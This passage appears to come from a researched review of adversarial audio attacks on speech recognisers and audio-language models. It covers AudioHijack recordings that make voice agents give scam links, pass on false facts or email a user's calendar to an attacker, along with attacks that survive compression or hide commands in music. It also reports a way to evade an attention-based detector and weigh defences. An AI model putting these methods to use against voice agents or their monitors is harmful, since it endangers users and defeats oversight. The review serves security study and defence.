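For each model and target reply, the researchers altered a 15-second recording using 100 requests, some typed and some spoken, and then tested it with 100 others. This gave 13,000 trials but only 130 altered recordings, so the experiment covers a wide range of requests but a much narrower range of sounds. The test requests were new, but they were the same kinds of questions as those used to alter the recordings because both sets came from the same two public collections.

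On average, the exact target text appeared in 89% to 95% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour, and the model behaved as the attacker intended in 84% to 94%. Three language models judged the behaviour because grading so many replies by hand was impractical. The two rates differ partly because a model can write the target text and then depart from it. For example, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes repeated a false fact and corrected it in the next sentence.

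SpeechGPT was the exception, producing the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of trials. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook, which has just 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two token-based models. A smaller codebook gives the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. The explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT differs from the others in many ways, and they did not test one model with codebooks of different sizes. Even if the explanation is right, using a smaller codebook as a defence would discard detail that a model needs for its ordinary work.

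Three of the models can use tools, which are outside functions that a model runs by writing a command in a fixed format. Each had access to web search, file downloads, a calendar and email. A trial succeeded only if the model called the right tool, wrote the command correctly and filled in the attacker's details. Averaged over the three models, the success rate ranged from 96% for a web search to 79% for listing the user's calendar entries and then emailing them to the attacker.

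Voxtral-Mini completed that two-step task in only 59% of trials, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which nobody had added as a defence. This result suggests that a confirmation step helps when a user would recognise the harmful action as odd, although the experiment did not include users who might click "yes" out of habit.

### Requests, randomness and clip length

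The method works across different requests mainly because its signals are fitted to many of them. On Voxtral-Mini, signals fitted to a single request produced the intended behaviour with other requests in 18% to 65% of trials, depending on the behaviour. Signals fitted to many requests did so in more than 77% of trials for every behaviour, and directing the model's attention to the recording added between 1 and 14 percentage points to that. Success was above 64% with only 20 requests and above 85% with 50, so an attacker does not need a large collection.

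The length of the user's request made little difference, although success fell slightly once requests passed 100 tokens and varied more when they were spoken. Models also choose their words with some randomness, which an attacker cannot control. Even with the randomness setting at nearly twice Voxtral-Mini's default, success stayed above 60% for everything except tool use. Success fell further there because tool commands must follow an exact format.

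Clip length had a larger effect. At 7.5 seconds, the altered recording still produced each behaviour in at least 63% of trials, and at 10 seconds in at least 75%. A longer clip helps when the attacker can alter all of it. When only 15 seconds of a long recording are altered, the rest competes for the model's attention. Chen and colleagues tested this with recordings of company earnings calls, using Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and the false claim that it could not hear anything:

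| Length of recording | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 76% |
| 7 minutes | 73% |
| 9 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 58% |

Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate back to 89%, so an attacker can compensate for a longer recording by changing more of it. Computing time rose from 32 minutes for the shortest recording to 107 for the longest. The researchers' hardware could not handle recordings longer than ten minutes, and a typical podcast or meeting is longer. The test also used one of the simplest behaviours. The success rate might fall faster with length if the model had to produce a scam link or tool command, which must be exactly right.

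### Tests on Microsoft and Mistral services

Microsoft and Mistral publish the weights of some models that they also offer as online services. Chen and colleagues used this to attack three commercial voice agents, by computing altered recordings on local copies and sending the files to the services. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal-instruct and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini-latest correspond to models they had already attacked locally. Mistral's Voxtral-Small-latest has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model with 24 billion weights, which makes it the largest model in the study. The services produced the intended behaviour at these rates:

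| Intended behaviour | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct | Voxtral-Mini-latest | Voxtral-Small-latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Passing on a false fact | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a scam link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates overstate how often the attack works, because the 50 trials the researchers sent for each behaviour had all already succeeded on a local model. On the local Phi-4 model, tool misuse worked about 85% of the time. If the failures there would also have failed on Microsoft's service, the overall rate would be closer to 49% (0.85 × 0.58) than to 58%. An attacker can make the same selection by testing recordings privately and releasing only those that work. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how well a careful attacker's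 chosen recording would work, though not to the method's success rate from start to finish.

The attack worked on the services even though they described the available tools in slightly different wording from the local models. An attacker therefore does not need an exact copy of the service, as long as the underlying model is the same or nearly the same. When the language model differed, as in Voxtral-Small, the success rate for scam links fell from 52% to 14%, even though the audio encoder was identical. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still transfers poorly between unrelated families of models. In their later study of voice agents, Liu and colleagues describe AudioHijack as a white-box attack with a relatively narrow strategy.

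The term "voice agent" is also broader than what the researchers tested. They sent sound files to a model through a programming interface, together with tools they had defined themselves, and used placeholder web and email addresses. They did not test a phone, a smart speaker or a finished assistant with its own permissions and warnings. They did not play the recordings through a loudspeaker. Each trial measured the response to one manipulated input, so the success rates do not cover later conversations. The experiment does show that one altered file can steer a model under many requests the attacker has never seen. Adding a warning about injected commands to the model's instructions reduced most of the success rates only slightly. Both companies received a report of the weakness.

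### Files that pass through compression

Messaging apps, internet calls and streaming sites often compress an attacker's sound file before it reaches the model. Compression discards detail that people are unlikely to miss, and faint perturbations tend to consist of such detail, so compression could remove them. The experiments with AudioHijack varied the request, the clip and the model's randomness, but not the compression.

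Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, studied this obstacle with full access to three open models. They compared two ways of making a perturbation. The first changed the audio samples directly, as most earlier attacks had done. The second used a neural codec, a program trained on data to compress sound. They converted the recording into the codec's internal representation, changed it there and converted it back into sound. With both methods, they optimized the perturbation to survive Opus, a compression format common in calls and messaging, and the resulting perturbations were equally strong.

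One test altered 50 recordings of routine banking requests to make Qwen2-Audio output a sentence such as a transfer confirmation. After compression, perturbations made directly in the samples succeeded at most 26% of the time. Those made inside the codec succeeded 80% to 88% of the time after Opus compression and 74% to 90% after MP3, which was not used in the search for them. The codec perturbations had more of their energy below 4 kHz, where compression programs preserve the most detail. They succeeded only 2% of the time after compression with AAC, another common format. On Qwen2.5-Omni, however, the same kind of attack still worked after AAC compression in 54% to 66% of banking trials.

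Perturbations had to be louder to survive compression. Those in the comparison had an SNR of about 5.8 dB, or roughly a quarter of the power of the speech, whereas Olivier and Raj had needed only a ten-thousandth to ruin transcripts. The speech remained largely intelligible by an automatic measure, but the perturbations were much stronger than the faint changes in the early file experiments. Longer targets were also harder to produce. Targets of up to eight words worked reliably at all but the lowest quality level, while success declined at 15 to 20 words and collapsed at around 32, although this test used only three recordings.

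The setting was also easier than AudioHijack's in one respect, because no separate user made an unpredictable request. The attacker's recording was itself the bank call, the job interview or the uploaded song. Roh and colleagues showed that a perturbation can survive compression, and Chen and colleagues showed that one can work under unknown requests, but neither study tested both together. The attacker also needed full access to the target model, because a perturbation made for any one of the three models failed on the other two unless the attacker ran a new search.

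## Experiments on hidden or defended models

An attacker without a model's weights must either query the model or rely on transfer, which means reusing attacks built on another model. Transfer usually works poorly when the attacker wants the model to produce a chosen sentence. Causing any error at all is much easier, as is attacking a hidden model that shares components with a public one.

### Why chosen phrases rarely transfer

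In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks designed to produce a chosen phrase almost never transferred from one speech recogniser to another, even when both had been trained identically. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the causes in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). They began with DeepSpeech, but no attack transferred whichever part of the system they changed, so they could not tell which parts affected transfer.

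They therefore built a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 weights and a vocabulary of nine spoken digits, and trained five copies of it in the same way. They made 4,050 altered recordings and tested each one on the four copies that had played no part in its design. The chosen digit came out 42% of the time. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time and retrained:

| Change | Transfer rate |
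|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of the hand-written spectrogram stage | 60% |
| No recurrent network (the part that carries information from one moment to the next) | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character for each frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in each recording instead of one | 4% |

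The form and length of the output matter most. A recogniser that writes text must assign the right character to many successive frames, and a few errors can make the phrase wrong. If each digit succeeded independently 42% of the time, all four would succeed about 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. Real sentences are longer than four digits, and real vocabularies contain hundreds of thousands of words.

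The attack did not limit how loud the perturbation could be, so faintness does not explain the low rates. But the recogniser was very small and of an older design. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind were unlikely to make real recognisers output chosen phrases, though an experiment with spoken digits is too limited to support that conclusion. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) had already argued the opposite, that gradient-based audio attacks can transfer.

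The results help explain why systems that identify speakers are easier targets. These systems give one label to a whole recording, and attacks on models that work this way transferred 99% of the time. Abdullah and colleagues suggest making the systems check the spoken words, so that an attacker would also have to fool a speech recogniser.

### Shared training and shared encoders

Newer recognisers often learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech before they learn to transcribe, a step called self-supervised pretraining. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that attacks designed to make a recogniser output a chosen phrase transfer far better between models trained this way. They altered 85 short recordings at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, using two pretrained recognisers together to design the perturbation and a third to decide when to stop. They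 then tested the altered recordings on 12 other recognisers.

Their score is roughly the share of words that match the target, not the share of recordings that produced the whole phrase. Six recognisers pretrained on the same or closely related speech scored between 50% and 81%. Two pretrained on other collections scored about 20%, and four without self-supervised pretraining scored between 6% and 8%. All eight pretrained recognisers had a word error rate of at least 100% against the correct transcript.

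To check that pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained recognisers of the same design from scratch. This time counted by character, perturbations from well-trained pretrained models scored 25% to 46% on other pretrained models but only 4% to 8% on those trained from scratch. Two unrelated sentences would score 15% to 20%, so even the higher scores indicate only partial success.

Their explanation is that a targeted attack needs the two models to share many features, and self-supervised pretraining makes this more likely. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. The search method also mattered. Randomly switching off parts of the known models slowed the search, but without this step the perturbations fitted those models too closely to transfer.

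Better transfer also weakens a defence that relies on disagreement between recognisers. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) takes this defence from software engineering, where several independently built programs do the same job and differing answers indicate a fault. Two recognisers with the same pretraining are not independent in this sense, so one perturbation may mislead both.

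Many organisations adapt a public speech recogniser to their own language or customers, then keep the adapted version private. *TransferBreaker* tested whether this privacy protects against attack, using four public recognisers adapted to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations designed only on the public versions raised the private versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, without querying the private versions. The attack still worked after adaptation with up to 1,000 hours of speech. It was untargeted, so it shows that an outsider can ruin the transcripts but not that they can choose the words.

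A shared audio encoder helps an attacker for a similar reason. The language model receives only the encoder's output, so a perturbation that produces a misleading representation for one language model produces the same representation for any other that uses that encoder. The second language model may respond to it differently, which is most likely to defeat attacks that require an exact output. This fits the results on Voxtral-Small, where AudioHijack's false claims and refusals transferred much better than its scam links.

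According to AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), Chen considers closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic much harder to attack, but notes that they often contain open-source parts, including audio encoders. Chen's team was still investigating whether attackers could exploit these parts.

An attacker may also be able to find out which public component a hidden system contains. In *More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers* (2024), Ge, Chen and colleagues used a few hundred queries to identify the feature extractor inside a speaker-recognition system, then prepared their attacks on a local copy.

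### Attacks on commercial recognisers

Some attackers query the hidden recogniser directly instead of relying on transfer. They submit a sound, read the transcript, adjust the sound and try again. A transcript gives them far less information than a gradient would, so the search is slow. One search, against Google's speech-to-text service over an internet call, took up to about 1,500 queries. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that making many queries is costly, and that a sound found this way may stop working when the provider updates its recogniser.

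Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, attack a speech recogniser without querying it. They design each sound on a varied set of public recognisers, because a perturbation that misleads several different designs is more likely to mislead an unknown one.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Without Noticing?*, report the strongest results on commercial systems. Their method hides a spoken command in music and has two parts:

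- **Choosing the music.** For each candidate segment, the software calculates how much sound the music can mask at each frequency, then picks the segment that best covers the command. Dense electronic music covers more than soft piano.
- **Shaping the perturbation.** The search makes the altered music acoustically similar to the command and penalises sharp, irregular peaks, which tend to attract a listener's attention.

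The method succeeded in 100% of attacks played through a loudspeaker to three assistants, Gemini, Alexa and Doubao. Xu and colleagues describe similar success with files sent to five commercial speech-recognition services. Two earlier attacks, KENKU and Occam, reached 100% and 77.78% on the assistants. Seven successes in nine attempts would give 77.78%, so the number of trials may have been small. The researchers' conference slides don't include the number of trials or queries, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attack is or how much effort it takes.

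The main improvement was in how the music sounded to people. In the listening study for *Hearing Without Noticing?*, 55.6% of 200 participants judged the altered sounds to be harmless audio. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with more than 43% for an earlier method. The attack therefore relies on sounds that people can hear but tend not to recognise as commands, though nearly half of these listeners did not accept them as harmless audio.

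Commands can be hidden in speech as well as music. *EvilHarmony*, another attack on hidden recognisers, hid the command "what is the weather" in a recording of two people debating. The researchers published the results that Tencent's speech-recognition service gave for the recording with and without the command.

Researchers cannot always test commercial systems. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports that by early 2025 Microsoft's Azure and Amazon had restricted access to their speaker-recognition services to prevent misuse. The team sought permission to test the systems of two smaller companies, PicoVoice and Phonexia, but did not get it, so they used public models instead. They expect their results to carry over to commercial products because the designs are similar, but this is untested.

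### Altering the sound before the model receives it

Many defences exploit the fragility of perturbations. WaveGuard (Hussain et al., 2021) makes a slightly distorted copy of each recording, for example by rounding its samples, resampling it or filtering it, and the recogniser transcribes both versions. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same text both times, but a perturbation that only just works should fail in the distorted copy. WaveGuard therefore flags a recording if its two transcripts differ greatly.

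Dompteur, which Eisenhofer and colleagues published in the same year, removes the parts of a sound that people cannot hear, including those that louder sounds mask. An attacker then has to change something audible. Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simple filtering removes perturbations hidden by masking, so they left such hiding out of their comparison of ways to disguise an attack. Dompteur offers less protection against attacks that people can hear but mistake for music or room echo.

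Purification rebuilds the whole recording. Usually, software adds random noise to mask the perturbation, and a generative model trained on ordinary speech then removes the noise. This should remove the perturbation too, but it may also remove some of the detail that the recogniser needs.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, compared several of these defences on Whisper's small model. They included adversarial training, in which developers train the recogniser to transcribe altered recordings correctly. For WaveGuard, they measured the transcription errors that remained after its processing. None of the attacks used the defended models in its search. These were the word error rates on English speech:

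| Attack | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | Purification (AudioPure) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Basic gradient attack (PGD) | 61.1% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Gradient attack built for transfer (VMI-FGSM) | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sound that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
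| Feature attack | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

The sound that silences Whisper, from the work of Raina, Ma and colleagues described earlier, worked almost perfectly against the unprotected model, but removing high frequencies made it nearly harmless. Its success against the unprotected model is therefore weak evidence that it would work against a system with even a simple filter.

The same result is also weak evidence that the filter is an effective defense, because nobody had designed the sound to survive filtering. An attacker who expected a filter could apply it at every step of the search, as in expectation over transformation, and keep only the changes that still worked after filtering.

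Liao and colleagues' feature attack shows how much a defence can depend on the type of perturbation it expects. An encoder converts the speech into features, the attacker changes them, and a vocoder (a program that turns features into sound) produces a new waveform, which has no separate layer of added noise for a defence to remove. The attack also transferred to recognisers of other designs, with word error rates of about 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0.

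The feature attack limits the change in the features to a tenth of their size but does not directly limit the change in the waveform, so the table does not compare equally audible attacks. It also covers only untargeted attacks, and forcing a chosen command through the same defences might be harder.

Purification can make transcription less accurate for people who are not under attack. On Mandarin speech, AudioPure raised the share of wrong characters in unaltered recordings from 6.3% to 27.7%. *TransferBreaker* found that a different purifier, tested on Portuguese, raised word errors on ordinary speech from 12.5% to 29.4% and reduced errors under attack from 83.6% to 54.4%. A standard noise remover did little damage to ordinary speech but left 62.5% of words wrong under attack.

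Systems that verify a speaker's identity can compare the speaker's scores, instead of transcripts, before and after purifying the recording. A large change suggests an attack. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) criticises this method for assuming that the attacker designed the sound using the same model as the detector. Attackers often use a different model, and the score may then change in other ways.

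Their own detector learns only from genuine speech and flags recordings that differ from it. They tested it on 628,000 attack samples made with four methods against eight models, including samples played through loudspeakers. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, meaning it missed 11.2% of attacks when set to reject the same share of genuine recordings. It outperformed the alternatives they tested, but a bank using it at this setting would turn away about one genuine caller in nine.

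### Adversarial training and what the attacker knows

In standard adversarial training, the developer keeps computing new perturbations against the model as it learns and trains it to transcribe the altered recordings correctly. *TransferBreaker* adds perturbations designed on the public model that the private one is based on, because an outsider would probably use that public model to design an attack. It also trains the private model's encoder to represent an altered recording much as the public model represents the clean one.

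Against perturbations from the public model, standard adversarial training cut the average word error rate from 92.6% to 42.8%, and the new method cut it to 27.8%. Errors on ordinary speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. With the new method, one training pass through about 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.2 hours for a medium-sized Whisper model, compared with 2.91 hours for standard adversarial training and 0.42 hours for ordinary training.

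These figures assume an attacker who has only the public model. The researchers also tested attackers who knew the defence and used it to train a substitute for the private model, and one who had the private model itself. Averaged over two recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, the word error rates of the protected models were:

| What the attacker has | Word error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| The public model only | 25.9% |
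| The defence method and other training data | 44.6% |
| The defence method and the same training data | 49.1% |
| The private model's weights | 57.8% |

Knowing the defence method helped the attacker more than any later step, and developers reveal the method when they publish a defence. This knowledge also removed most of the new method's advantage over standard adversarial training. Across three recognisers in the same two languages, when the attacker used a substitute model trained on other data, the error rate was 43.1% with the new method and 45.0% with standard adversarial training. When the attacker had the private model's weights, the two methods performed almost equally.

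The defence still helps against an informed attacker, since unprotected models did much worse even when the attacker had only the public version. But a developer who looked only at the first row of the table would greatly overestimate the protection.

### Defences for audio-language models

An audio-language model can follow written warnings and review its own replies, which a plain speech recogniser cannot do. Chen and colleagues tested both defences against AudioHijack on Voxtral-Mini. The warning described hidden instructions, gave one example each of a normal and a hijacked reply, and told the model to ignore anything injected. It lowered the attack's success rate by less than 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, for most kinds of misbehaviour. It helped more against refusals and scam links. The attack still worked even though the researchers had designed the altered recordings for the model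 without the warning.

In the self-check, the model compared its reply with the user's request and judged whether the reply followed an injected command. It caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary replies. It did better when the reply was openly malicious, but it missed almost every attack that made the model refuse or falsely claim it couldn't hear. Models sometimes give such replies for legitimate reasons, so the text alone offers little evidence of an attack.

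Chen and colleagues also adapted WaveGuard for models that produce conversational replies instead of transcripts. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs before and after distorting the sound. They measured detection by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. Guessing gives 0.5, and all four distortions scored below 0.6. They think the distortions failed to remove AudioHijack's echo-like changes. Because they replaced WaveGuard's original measure, the result is only weak evidence about how well WaveGuard protects a speech recogniser.

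Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with scores of 0.71 to 0.85. But the equal error rate was 21% to 36%, too high for a system that has to handle many ordinary recordings.

The most successful detector used measurements from inside the model. AudioHijack works partly by shifting the model's attention from the user's request to the recording, so Chen and colleagues measured how attention was divided between the two and trained a simple classifier on the results. The classifier caught 93% of attacks (its recall), and 98% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The check requires access to the model's internal workings, so it suits providers better than businesses that rent a closed model.

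Precision depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and ordinary recordings, a precision of 0.98 would mean false alarms on about 2% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, in a service where one recording in a thousand was altered, about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. A provider might respond to an alarm by asking the user to confirm an action, but it could hardly block every flagged recording.

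Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and made the attack draw less of the model's attention to the recording. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 0.10. This attacker changed only one setting. A more determined attacker could include the detector's score in the search and look for sounds that steer the model without raising an alarm, so even a recall of 0.69 may be too optimistic.

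## Playback tests with loudspeakers, rooms and distance

A perturbation that nearly always works as a file may fail half the time when played aloud in a room. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, reviewed 86 studies of attacks on systems that identify people by voice. One attack succeeded 98% of the time on files and 50% of the time through a loudspeaker. Another fell from 95.1% to 50%. Most of the studies tested attacks only on files, so they offer no such comparison. The survey doesn't give the number of file-only studies, and it leaves out speech recognition research unrelated to identity.

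### From the loudspeaker to the model

Playback changes a sound in several ways, and each of them can weaken a perturbation.

1. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and a small one produces very little bass. This changes the balance between parts of the perturbation that have to work together.
2. The sound reaches the microphone directly and again after bouncing off walls and furniture. An echo that travels one metre further arrives about 3 milliseconds later, or 47 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Echoes can also cancel part of the direct sound. For a 2 kHz tone, an echo that travels 8.6 cm further arrives half a cycle late and works against it. Moving the microphone a few centimetres changes which frequencies cancel.
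3. Sound weakens with distance, while the background noise at the microphone stays the same. Ignoring echoes, the sound drops by 14 dB between 10 and 50 cm from a small source, and by another 16 dB between 50 cm and three metres.
4. The microphone has an uneven response of its own. Software in the phone may then suppress noise or echoes, and part of the perturbation with them.
5. Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down to keep speech at a steady level. A constant change in volume affects the speech and the perturbation equally, but a changing one distorts the perturbation's pattern over time and makes room noise louder in the pauses.
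6. The device may compress the recording before sending it to a server, which discards some of the faint detail.
7. The recording doesn't start at exactly the same sample as the original file, so the recogniser's short frames divide the sound at different points.

Timing is a bigger problem when the attacker plays a perturbation over somebody's live speech. The attacker can't control which part of the perturbation coincides with which syllable, whereas a delay moves both together if they are in the same clip. Kamel and colleagues argue that when a perturbation changes each sample by less than 0.002, a timing error of under a millisecond can be enough to defeat it.

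### Simulating the room in advance

An attacker can prepare for much of this distortion by using room impulse responses. A room impulse response is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single, extremely short click: the direct sound, followed by every echo with its own delay and strength. Any other sound is a series of such clicks at different volumes, so the same response predicts what the room will do to it:

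y(t) = Σₖ r(k) · x′(t − k) + n(t)

Here x′ is the altered recording, r(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives k samples after the click, n is background noise and y is what the microphone records. The attacker applies this calculation at every step of the search and averages over many rooms, as in expectation over transformation. For example, *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 615 impulse responses that other researchers had measured in real places.

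An impulse response describes only effects that are the same for every sound. Gain control, noise suppression and compression vary with the sound, so they need a different kind of model. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate playback, using pairs of original and replayed recordings with about 12.5 hours of speech in all. The network takes a clean recording and a label for the loudspeaker and phone, then predicts what that phone would record. The attack starts from a simulated replay and stops only when a simulated replay of the altered recording passes as the target speaker. This raised the attack's success rate after real playback by an average of 17.8 percentage points.

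A perturbation designed for playback tends to be louder, because it has to work in every room the attacker simulates. Echoes and loudspeakers also blur fine detail, so the attacker has to rely on broader patterns that take more energy.

Background noise makes these attacks harder. Jin and colleagues list noise levels of about 40 dB in a bedroom and 51 dB outdoors. If speech reaches a phone at 60 dB, a perturbation with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 dB arrives at 30 dB, which is 10 dB below the bedroom noise and 21 dB below the outdoor noise. A designed perturbation can still work when it is quieter than random noise, but it needs some margin beyond what would be enough without noise.

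Researchers were already working on playback when Carlini and Wagner published their experiments on audio files. CommanderSong (2018) hid voice commands in songs, which an attacker could spread through ordinary media. Yakura and Sakuma (2019) accounted for echoes and noise when searching for adversarial sounds, then played the results to DeepSpeech through a loudspeaker. Qin and colleagues (2019) hid perturbations beneath louder sounds but tested them only in simulated rooms. Devil's Whisper (2020) attacked commercial assistants without access to their weights.

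### Tests that only spoil the transcript

The largest recent effect on speech recognition comes from the feature attack by Liao and colleagues, which alters a recording's speech features and then rebuilds the sound. They played 100 English sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors, at a fixed volume, with smartphones facing it. The recogniser got 7.45% of words wrong in the unaltered recordings and 78.23% in the altered ones. Both sets went through the same loudspeaker and phones, so the equipment can't explain the difference.

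The attack still worked when played aloud, even though the search included no simulated room, probably because the attack adds no separate layer of noise for echoes to blur. But the test used only one indoor set-up, and the paper doesn't state the distance or name the recogniser. The test also measured only errors, so it doesn't show that an attacker could choose the words the recogniser outputs.

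Jin and colleagues tested named products, but on a much smaller scale. Their system, AudioShield, is meant to protect people from eavesdroppers who transcribe calls automatically. It adds one reusable perturbation to the internal representation of a speech generator, which then produces the altered speech. They played the results from a laptop in a room of about 5.4 by 3.6 metres to phones running three assistants. A clip counted as a success if the assistant responded and got at least half the characters wrong:

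| Distance | Google Assistant | Amazon Alexa | Apple Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 cm | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 cm | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The researchers played each clip three times and kept the best result, so these figures overstate how often a single playback works. If the three playbacks were independent, a 50% success rate would correspond to about 21% per playback. The samples are also small. With five successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%.

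Some of the successes may have had little to do with the perturbation. Jin and colleagues noticed that certain older attacks worked better at 20 cm than at 10 cm, because the assistant misheard more words at the greater distance. Testing unaltered clips at each distance would separate the effect of the perturbation from that of distance. The test by Liao and colleagues includes this comparison, but the results for the assistants do not.

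Jin and colleagues also report an average success rate of 87.5% in a real-time test, but the perturbation in that test did not travel through the air. A laptop recorded the speech, and AudioShield then altered the recording before passing it to the calling software. The test is relevant to people who want to protect their own calls, but not to an attacker with a loudspeaker.

### Tests with a chosen result

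Wang and colleagues tried to make voice-identification systems accept one person as another. They used three phones and three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300, in a soundproof studio with the loudspeaker 30 cm from the phone. Their collection contains roughly 584,000 playback recordings, far more than the other studies. After playback, the attacks still succeeded at least 33.5% of the time.

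The studio removed most of the background noise, so the result is better evidence about the effects of loudspeakers and phones than about those of ordinary rooms. The perturbations were also not necessarily faint. They could change each sample by up to 0.01, and for speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05, changing every sample by that much would give an SNR of only 14 dB.

Larger changes to the voice can survive playback, and attackers can make them without electronics. In one experiment described by Kamel and colleagues, attackers spoke through plastic pipes cut to shift the resonances of their voices, and the system took them for the target speaker 60% of the time. Kamel and colleagues also rate cloned voices as more robust to playback than small perturbations, because the resonances that identify a speaker remain recognisable after passing through a room. However, anyone nearby would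 hear the voice and, if the attacker used a pipe, see it.

Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, tested sounds such as gunshots and sirens rather than speech. They designed their attacks on public CLAP models, which match sounds with written descriptions and which many other audio systems reuse. One attack added a small perturbation to an existing recording. The other generated a new sound, such as a gunshot that people would recognise but the model would label as something else. The researchers then aimed the attacks at a different model, which they had never queried.

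A small studio loudspeaker played the sounds outdoors in Hollywood on a Friday evening, and in a parked car with the engine off and the windows closed. An iPhone 16 Pro or a professional microphone recorded them from 18 inches (46 cm) away. The phone served only as a recorder, with its adjustable sound processing turned off, so the test didn't include the gain control and noise suppression that a phone app might apply.

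The hardest target was Audio Flamingo 2, whose sound encoder shares no weights with the public models. When given the phone recordings, it assigned the attacker's chosen label to 18–19% of the generated sounds, but to only 1.25–11.8% of the recordings with small perturbations. One of the two sound collections has ten categories, so random answers would match the chosen label about 10% of the time. Without any attack, the model identified only 40–49% of ordinary clips correctly.

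Most of the generated sounds' failures seem to have come from the unfamiliar model rather than from playback. As files, they had fooled Audio Flamingo 2 in 8.2% of cases on one collection and 31.1% on the other, an average of about 20%. After playback, the small perturbations at the stronger setting remained effective against the public models used to design them, at an average SNR of about 28 to 32 dB. A fairly faint perturbation can thus work across half a metre of air when the attacker has the model and needs to change only one label. A command of several words is a harder target, and Torp and colleagues didn't test speech recognisers.

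The generated sounds did better on both transfer and physical robustness, although Kamel and colleagues argue in their survey that improving one tends to weaken the other. These results suggest that the trade-off mainly affects attackers who must keep a particular recording almost unchanged.

Distance also affects attacks on audio-language models. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) had full access to eight such models and played them undisguised sounds from three metres away. The models gave the reply the researchers had chosen 30% to 70% of the time.

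### Inaudible, targeted, over the air and on an unknown model

An attacker in somebody's living room would ideally have a sound that nobody notices, that produces a chosen result, that works through a loudspeaker and that doesn't require access to the model. The recent tests compare as follows:

| Study | Target and goal | Access to the model | Distance and place | Devices | Trials | Audibility | Success |
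|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Speech recogniser, any error | Recogniser not named | Indoors, distance not stated | Loudspeaker to smartphones | 100 sentences | Ten listeners found 86% of pairs indistinguishable | 78.23% of words wrong, against 7.45% unaltered |
| Jin and colleagues | Three assistants, any large error | None | 10 to 50 cm, one room | Laptop to two phones | 10 clips per assistant and distance, best of three plays | Automatic quality score of 2.45 out of 5, against 3.99 for clean speech | 3 to 8 of 10 at 50 cm |
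| Wang and colleagues | Voice identification, chosen speaker | Full access or transfer | 30 cm, soundproof studio | Three loudspeakers, three phones | About 584,000 recordings | Each sample changed by at most 0.01 | At least 33.5% |
| Torp and colleagues, generated sounds | Sound classifier, chosen label | None | 46 cm, outdoors and parked car | Studio loudspeaker to iPhone | Clips from two collections | Plainly audible, resembling ordinary sounds | 18% to 19% |
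| Torp and colleagues, small perturbations | Sound classifier, chosen label | None | As above | As above | As above | Average SNR of 28 to 39 dB | 1.25% to 11.8% |
| Chen and colleagues (AudioJailbreak) | Audio-language models, chosen reply | Full | 1 to 3 metres, one room | Smart speaker to iPhone | Eight models | Not disguised | 30% to 70% at 3 metres |

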